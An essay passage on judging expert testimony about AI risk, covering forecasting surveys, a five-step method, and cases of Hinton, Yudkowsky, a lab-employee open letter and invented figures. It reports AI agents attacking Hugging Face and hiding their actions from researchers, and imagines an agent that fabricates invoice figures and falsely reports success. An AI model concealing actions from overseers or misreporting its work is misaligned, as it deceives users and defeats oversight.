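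Forecasts of things that have since happened are a better test. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 per cent. The institute concluded that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress.

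That test had only 15 problems, so the experts expected about two correct solutions and GPT-5.2 produced five. According to a note below the institute's post, earlier systems had already solved three of the problems between them, though none had solved more than one. The improvement was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest. But the institute had already found, in a September 2025 paper, that both domain experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

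The 2026 round produced a similar result. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete with 80 per cent success, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

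On these tests, the experts expected too little of AI, although people who choose a career in the field might well be too optimistic about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mentions that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

It is not clear that superforecasters do better than experts. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups made similar forecasts on most questions, and where they differed, experts tended to predict more progress. Judging by the programming test, that tendency would have made their forecasts more accurate. But in 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks, at the same 80 per cent success rate, by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

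Both groups have also raised their estimates of how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, about where the experts had started. Perhaps the experts had seen something first, but nobody can check either group's estimates until 2040.

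We can't tell from these results whether people who contribute to AI research predict it better than people who don't, because the institute's "median expert" might be an economist. To find out, somebody would have to score forecasts on the same questions from published AI researchers and from equally well-informed people who have never published. The results so far also come from a few tests during one period of fast progress, so they are close to repeated measurements of a single surprise. Someone who underestimates how soon AI will write good software has not necessarily underestimated the risk of extinction, which also depends on whether people can control such systems.

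The institute hopes to identify the panellists who were most accurate on questions like the programming one and then see what they believe about other topics. That would select experts for their judgement rather than their papers. An economist with a good score would count for more than a celebrated researcher with a bad one, at least on how fast AI will improve, but there will be no scores for forecasts about extinction.

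## Weighing an individual who speaks on AI risk

Most people hear about AI risk from individuals, such as a Nobel laureate on a podcast or an engineer who has just resigned, and have to decide how much to rely on what that person says. The dispositional reading, the record reading and the competence account lead to different decisions. The differences are easier to see if the listener takes five steps in a fixed order.

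### Five steps

1. State the exact claim. A speaker may make half a dozen claims in one interview. Someone who thinks of expertise as a record is especially likely to run them together, because a famous discovery seems to lend support to whatever its discoverer says next.

2. Name the field that the claim belongs to. On the dispositional reading, this has to be a field that somebody can advance, and it is doubtful whether anyone can now advance the study of whether AI will cause human extinction. A strict listener will then find no experts on it, while a lenient one may call the field "AI" and accept anybody who can improve a chatbot. On a competence account, the listener needs a field in which some people judge better than others, and she may not be able to tell whether extinction is one.

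3. Ask what the speaker's record shows about her present ability. On the record reading a past contribution is enough, so the listener will trust people who have fallen behind and overlook people whose work is secret. On the other two views the record is only evidence, and it weakens with age. A listener who follows the dispositional reading will look for recent research, and may miss someone who publishes nothing but reliably spots other people's mistakes.

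4. Ask whether that ability bears on the claim. This step is easy to forget on the dispositional reading, which concerns the ability to advance a whole field. A competence account directs the listener to the right question, but if she cannot assess the speaker's judgement, she may decide that people who agree with her judge soundly.

5. Look for an independent check, meaning something that could show the speaker to be wrong and does not depend on the speaker's word. It might be a repeated experiment, a forecast that has come due or a knowledgeable person with the opposite interest. A listener who accepts only active researchers as checkers may end up asking people who share the speaker's training, data and employer.

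### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton helped popularise backpropagation, the usual method of training neural networks, and co-wrote the 2012 paper that set off their current boom. He is now 78 and no longer works for a company that builds AI systems, but he gave a series of interviews in the autumn of 2026.

Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Geoffrey Hinton's argument that an AI system may derive harmful subgoals from a harmless goal. A moderately intelligent system given the goal of reducing carbon dioxide might conclude that it should get rid of people, whereas a really smart one would realise that its users wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Hinton also said that Congress may have only a year left to impose safety measures. According to Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, he puts the risk of AI destroying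 the human species within a few decades at 10 to 20 per cent. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) adds that he thinks existing systems may already be conscious in some way.

He has made at least one forecast with a date. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*, a Romanian report of his interview with *The Guardian*, says he expects an AI "Chernobyl" this year or next, such as an attack that causes a massive power cut or a failure that paralyses the financial system for a week.

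| Hinton's claim | Field | How far his ability bears on it | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems may derive harmful subgoals | Machine learning | Closely | Tests of current systems |
| An AI "Chernobyl" will happen by the end of 2027 | Computer security, power grids and banking | Partly | Waiting until 2028 |
| Congress may have a year left to act | AI progress and American politics | Partly on the first, hardly on the second | Other forecasters and people who know Congress |
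| AI has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity | No established field | Weakly | None in time to be useful |
| Existing systems may be conscious | Philosophy and the science of consciousness | Weakly | No agreed test |

Hinton's opinion deserves the most weight on subgoals, although listeners also have the least need to rely on it there, because he gives reasons they can follow and there is evidence apart from his opinion. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ma reports Hinton as saying that the agents had instructions to exploit a software flaw, but that they also worked out how to collaborate and hid what they did from researchers.

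People disagree about how much Hinton's research should count in judging the less checkable claims. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, considers him together with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who also did early work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The post says each has 30 to 40 years of knowledge, but it identifies only one big paper by any of them in the previous five years. It therefore supports trusting them as general experts on deep learning but not as "cutting-edge experimentalists".

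The three also persisted with neural networks from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, when the approach produced few advances. They turned out to be right, although perhaps for the wrong reasons. According to the post, they wanted to imitate the brain, but neural networks probably succeed because they can represent information in a very large number of dimensions, which researchers did not understand well at the time. A commenter replies that the pioneers imitated the brain because it was so capable, and did get capable systems. This seems fair, since somebody can show good judgment in choosing what to copy without knowing why it works. But judging where to look for a working machine is different from judging how that machine will affect the world.

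*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* concludes that the three pioneers deserve more weight than most other sources, but that any individual deserves less weight on AI risk than on most other subjects. Like nearly everyone else, the pioneers failed to predict how fast AI would progress, and according to the post, there are probably no real experts in forecasting it.

LeCun is the best reason to be cautious about judging expertise by a person's record. His record is much like Hinton's and Bengio's, but unlike them he does not believe that AI could threaten humanity's existence. On the record reading, all three are experts for life, so a listener can only count two against one. On the dispositional reading, she would ask which of them could still advance deep learning. LeCun might rank first because he stayed in research after Hinton left Google, but that would be an odd reason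 to believe him about extinction. On a competence account, she has to compare the reasons they give for their views on the risk.

The post begins with its author's friend, who did not believe in AI risk until he heard Hinton warn of it. The post says he should not have changed his mind so sharply. But critics had often objected that few modern machine-learning experts shared the worry. If that was why the friend ignored it, Hinton's warning was a good reason to stop, though a much weaker reason to adopt any particular probability.

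Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, attacked Hinton's figure in September 2026. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Huang is right, and the fourth step makes the same point. Hinton himself said that nobody could accurately calculate the risks of an unprecedented technology. But Huang has also insisted that there is virtually no chance of AI causing extinction by 2030, which is no more scientific. The two men may not disagree about the risk by 2030, since Hinton's figure covers decades.

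Hinton told *The Guardian* that he was not predicting anything specific. If you heard that a bus had a 10 per cent chance of crashing, he said, you would not get on. The argument would work just as well with 3 per cent, so it does not depend on Hinton's skill at estimating the risk. It depends on the risk not being negligible and on people giving up little by staying off the bus. Huang would presumably dispute both.

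On the dispositional reading, Hinton is probably still an expert on neural networks, though he might have a lot to learn before he could improve the newest systems. On the record reading, he is an expert regardless of what he has forgotten. On a competence account, he is an expert on how neural networks learn, an uncertain case on where AI is heading, and a layperson on Congress. Hinton is open about relying on his reputation. iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*, a Greek news report, quotes him as saying that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he must risk all of it.

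A listener should take his argument about subgoals seriously and examine it. She can treat his estimate of 10 to 20 per cent as a sign that a very well-informed man thinks the risk is substantial, without adopting the number. She should ask somebody else how long Congress has to act.

### Good researchers and good forecasters

Huang also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton's record of predictions is separate from the research that won him a Nobel Prize. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train them. Hinton knew image recognition very well, but his claim also depended on what radiologists do all day, which he did not know well. Still, "all" is an exaggeration, because his decision to stay with neural networks also rested on a prediction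 about their future, which proved correct.

The "Chernobyl" forecast will be easier to score. He was still giving the warning in November, when Kennedy (2026) interviewed him for *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. If no such disaster has happened by the start of 2028, listeners should trust his short-term forecasts less. But they will have learned little about extinction, which he expects to be possible over a much longer period.

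The best-known argument about a person's record of predictions concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky. He has no conventional academic credentials but did as much as anyone to develop the case that AI could destroy humanity. By 2022 he was saying that it almost certainly would. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that people should not defer to these estimates more than to those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

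Garfinkel gave several examples of overconfidence by Yudkowsky. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about twenty, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought that his own small team would build an AI surpassing humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights and little computing power to build a system that rapidly improved itself. AI has since advanced by using enormous amounts of computing power and data.

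Garfinkel chose these examples because they were bad, and he admitted that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. Hanson, for instance, had praised CYC, a project that now looks like a dead end. A list of one person's failures does not show whether he did worse than others forecasting the same things at the time.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record. Counting mistakes favors people who have never made a big claim, because they have no big mistakes to list. Ngo thought the main reason to defer to someone like Yudkowsky is to learn which ideas deserve attention, and that the exact probabilities matter less. Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually innovative thinker without having estimates that deserve unusual weight.

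Ngo preferred to correct Yudkowsky's estimates for overconfidence and then give them a good deal of weight. In his example, Yudkowsky thinks a claim 90 per cent likely and everybody else thinks it 10 per cent likely. A listener could halve Yudkowsky's figure and give it 30 per cent of the weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205.

She then puts the probability of the claim at about 20 per cent, twice what she would put it at if she ignored him. If she had not halved his figure, she would put it at 34 per cent.

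Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that the probabilities matter greatly to people making decisions now. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is below 50 per cent, preventing the pandemic makes a lasting difference in more than half of futures. A charity choosing between AI risk and pandemics needs to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

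Ngo is right about what to read, and Shah about how to spend money. Ngo admires Yudkowsky for something close to what Croce requires of an expert, the ability to contribute something new, while Garfinkel is asking for sound judgement. Yudkowsky could be very good at contributing new ideas and still give unreliable probabilities, so a listener should decide whether she wants new ideas or sound judgement from a speaker before asking whether he is an expert.

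Garfinkel conceded in reflections added after the discussion that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how far to defer to Yudkowsky. But he denied that pioneers are automatically reliable about their own ideas. The first person to take the Covid-19 lab-leak theory seriously, for example, is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers have usually thought about an idea longest, but they may be attached to it, and some were early only because they were too confident. People who resisted an idea and then accepted it have at least given some evidence of open-mindedness.

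By this standard, Hinton is better placed to speak about AI risk than about neural networks. He was a pioneer of neural networks but came late to worrying about AI risk. According to a comment on the LessWrong post, he became concerned while working on a brain-inspired learning method, when he realised that backpropagation was going to be better than any such method.

Garfinkel also imagined that Yudkowsky had never published anything, and that a magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would then have influenced no one, but his beliefs would be just as reliable. This is a problem for the record reading if a contribution means an effect on a community, because influence alone gives a listener no reason to trust somebody.

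### The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the text, which by then had 1,224 signatures. The signers write that the companies think they may be close to automating AI research. The signers see a real risk that progress "accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

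The first step matters here because the request is easy to overstate. The signers neither asked anyone to slow down now nor mentioned extinction. thezvi considers the mild wording a strength, since people could sign without sharing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, complains about it. He suspects that some signers understood "emerging risks" to include machines that wipe out humanity, while readers would think of software breaking out of a test. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone wants the tools, but it reveals little about how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

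SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that everyone who signed the call works at a company building the most capable AI models. Some are famous scientists, such as Chris Olah of Anthropic and John Schulman of Thinking Machines. Many others presumably do work that their employers keep secret, and some are not researchers. An outsider cannot tell from the names which of these others are researchers.

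On the dispositional reading, an engineer who improves unreleased models every week is an expert on them even if she has never published a paper. On the record reading, she is an expert only if secret results count as contributions, and even then a listener who relies on publications will wrongly overlook her. On a competence account, she is probably an expert on how fast her company's systems are improving. None of this makes her an expert on whether China would keep an agreement or how inspectors could verify one.

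So the signers' word deserves a lot of weight on whether AI companies are close to automating their research, since they can see evidence that outsiders cannot. The difficulty is the fifth step, because the more than 1,200 signers are not all independent witnesses. According to a count that thezvi quotes, 546 of the first 1,095 signatures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google came from Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording. Colleagues who have seen the same internal results and read the same memos may all make the same mistake.

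By the same count, the signers make up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so these shares are rough. They do not show that the other employees disagree, since some may not have seen the letter in time or may avoid signing things.

The signers' motives are unclear. They are asking for something that could hold back their own employers, which might be a reason to trust them more. But NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* reports a suggestion by the investor Michael Burry that AI companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations before selling shares to the public, or to hide a slowdown in progress. International limits could also protect the companies already in front. These suspicions don't show that the signers are wrong, but they are a reason to check their claims. The obvious way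 is to let outsiders examine the unreleased systems, and Hinton has suggested that the government should have independent evaluators to test models.

### A researcher in a stalled field

Suppose Ines has spent thirty years on AI systems that reason from logical rules written by hand. She has published ninety papers, but neither she nor anyone else has made much progress with these systems since about 2010. She tells a newspaper that chatbots will never be dangerous because they don't really reason. At a public hearing the next week, she says a company has not proved that its AI agent is safely confined, because the proof assumes that the computer's operating system has no flaws.

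On the record reading, Ines is an expert on AI, and her ninety papers make both her statements more credible. On the plain dispositional reading, she is not an expert because she can no longer advance her field, so neither statement gains credibility. A listener who wants to treat the two differently needs a competence account. Ines can judge proofs, which are the subject of her second statement, but her work has taught her much less about what neural networks will be able to do, which is the subject of her first.

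The second statement is also easy to check, because another logician can read the proof or someone can ask the company to list its assumptions. As for the first, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm whether or not they really reasoned.

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* recommends discounting AI researchers whose methods have achieved far less than deep learning. Its examples are Judea Pearl, who worries about AI risk, and Melanie Mitchell, who does not. Discounting them makes some sense for predictions about how capable neural networks will become, but the rule is too crude to apply generally. It would lead a listener to ignore Ines on the proof, and in the early 2000s it could have led people to ignore Hinton.

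A lack of recent results is weak evidence about Ines herself, because even able people rarely contribute to a stalled field. But the listener should ask why the field stalled. If its problems are merely hard, Ines's judgement of its methods may be excellent. If the methods were never going to work and she still cannot see it, that counts against her judgement, at least about which approaches to AI are promising.

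### A user who finds a fault

Paul, who is also invented, is an accountant who asks an AI agent to reconcile a year of invoices. The agent deletes a file by mistake, replaces it with one full of made-up figures and reports that everything is in order. Paul notices because he has a printed copy. He posts screenshots, safety researchers reproduce the behaviour, and the company changes how it trains the agent. Paul then says on television that AI systems have learned to plot against their users.

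On the record reading, Paul is now an expert on AI safety because he has contributed to it. That verdict is as implausible as it is for the farmer who ploughed up an important skull. On the dispositional reading, he is not an expert, since he would not know how to find a second fault. If he found one every month by careful probing, he would be more like a skilled Foldit player. On a competence account, he is an expert on accounting, which is how he knew the agent had invented the figures, but not on why it invented them.

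Paul is nevertheless the best source on what happened at his desk, because nobody else was there. This makes him an epistemic authority on the event, though not an expert on AI. A listener should take his report seriously straight away, ask for the agent's logs, and give his theory about plotting no extra weight. His trustworthiness hardly matters once other people have reproduced the fault.

A failed attempt to reproduce the behaviour may mean very little. If the agent behaves this way once in fifty times, somebody who repeats the task ten times has about an 82 per cent chance (0.98^10) of never seeing it. A company that tried ten times without seeing it would be wrong to dismiss Paul as an amateur on that basis.

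### Can laypeople take these steps?

A listener who could take all five steps perfectly would have little need for an expert. For example, to decide whether Hinton's ability bears on a claim about subgoals, she has to know something about how AI systems learn. Worsnip raises this worry about checking an expert's record, and it applies fully to the third and fourth steps.

The other steps require less of her. Anyone can notice that Huang was talking about 2030 and Hinton about the coming decades. Anyone will be able to find out whether an AI attack caused a massive power cut before 2028, provided investigators can establish the cause. Journalists can do some of the harder work for thousands of readers, for example by asking a second researcher which of a speaker's claims lie within his field.

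Perhaps a greater danger is that people will apply the steps strictly to speakers they dislike and loosely to others. A listener can guard against this by trying the same test on someone with a similar record and the opposite view. If she discounts LeCun on extinction because he is not a forecaster, she has to discount Hinton too.

This kind of scrutiny can also become a way to exclude critics. Garfinkel thinks some people are too dismissive of Yudkowsky because he lacks traditional credentials. People who complained that few machine-learning experts worried about AI risk were also judging the worry by who held it. That complaint is weaker now that Hinton and Bengio share the worry, but Huang responded that a scientist's word is not science. Hinton told NDTV that Huang has a large financial interest in fast progress because he wants to sell more chips, which is true but doesn't show that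 Huang is wrong.

People who worry about AI risk can be just as quick to disqualify their opponents. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort sceptics' arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that the sceptics are wrong. They do answer the arguments, for instance by pointing out that people can prepare for things they cannot predict. But they also attribute a lack of urgency about AI to a lack of education, an explanation that is hard to apply to Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and one of the sceptics they cite.

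Ngo saw a related danger in Garfinkel's post. He argued that discussions of whom to defer to affect people's status, so readers easily take a list of someone's mistakes as an instruction to think less of him. Another commenter feared that people would stop proposing bold ideas if nobody would listen to their next one after a single failure. Garfinkel maintained that the public should be able to discuss the records of influential intellectuals, since many people rely on their word. He is right about Yudkowsky, who had great influence in 2022, but treating a student that way would be harsher.

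The charge of exclusion is fair when people ask for credentials before they will consider an argument. The five steps are for deciding how far to take somebody's word, which a listener doesn't need to do if she can assess the reasons herself. Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky does not ask for deference and has explained his views at great length so that people can evaluate them. Similarly, Ines can show which assumption in the proof is doubtful, and Paul can hand over his logs. But an editor with room for one interview has to choose a guest before anyone has examined the arguments, and will probably choose Hinton.
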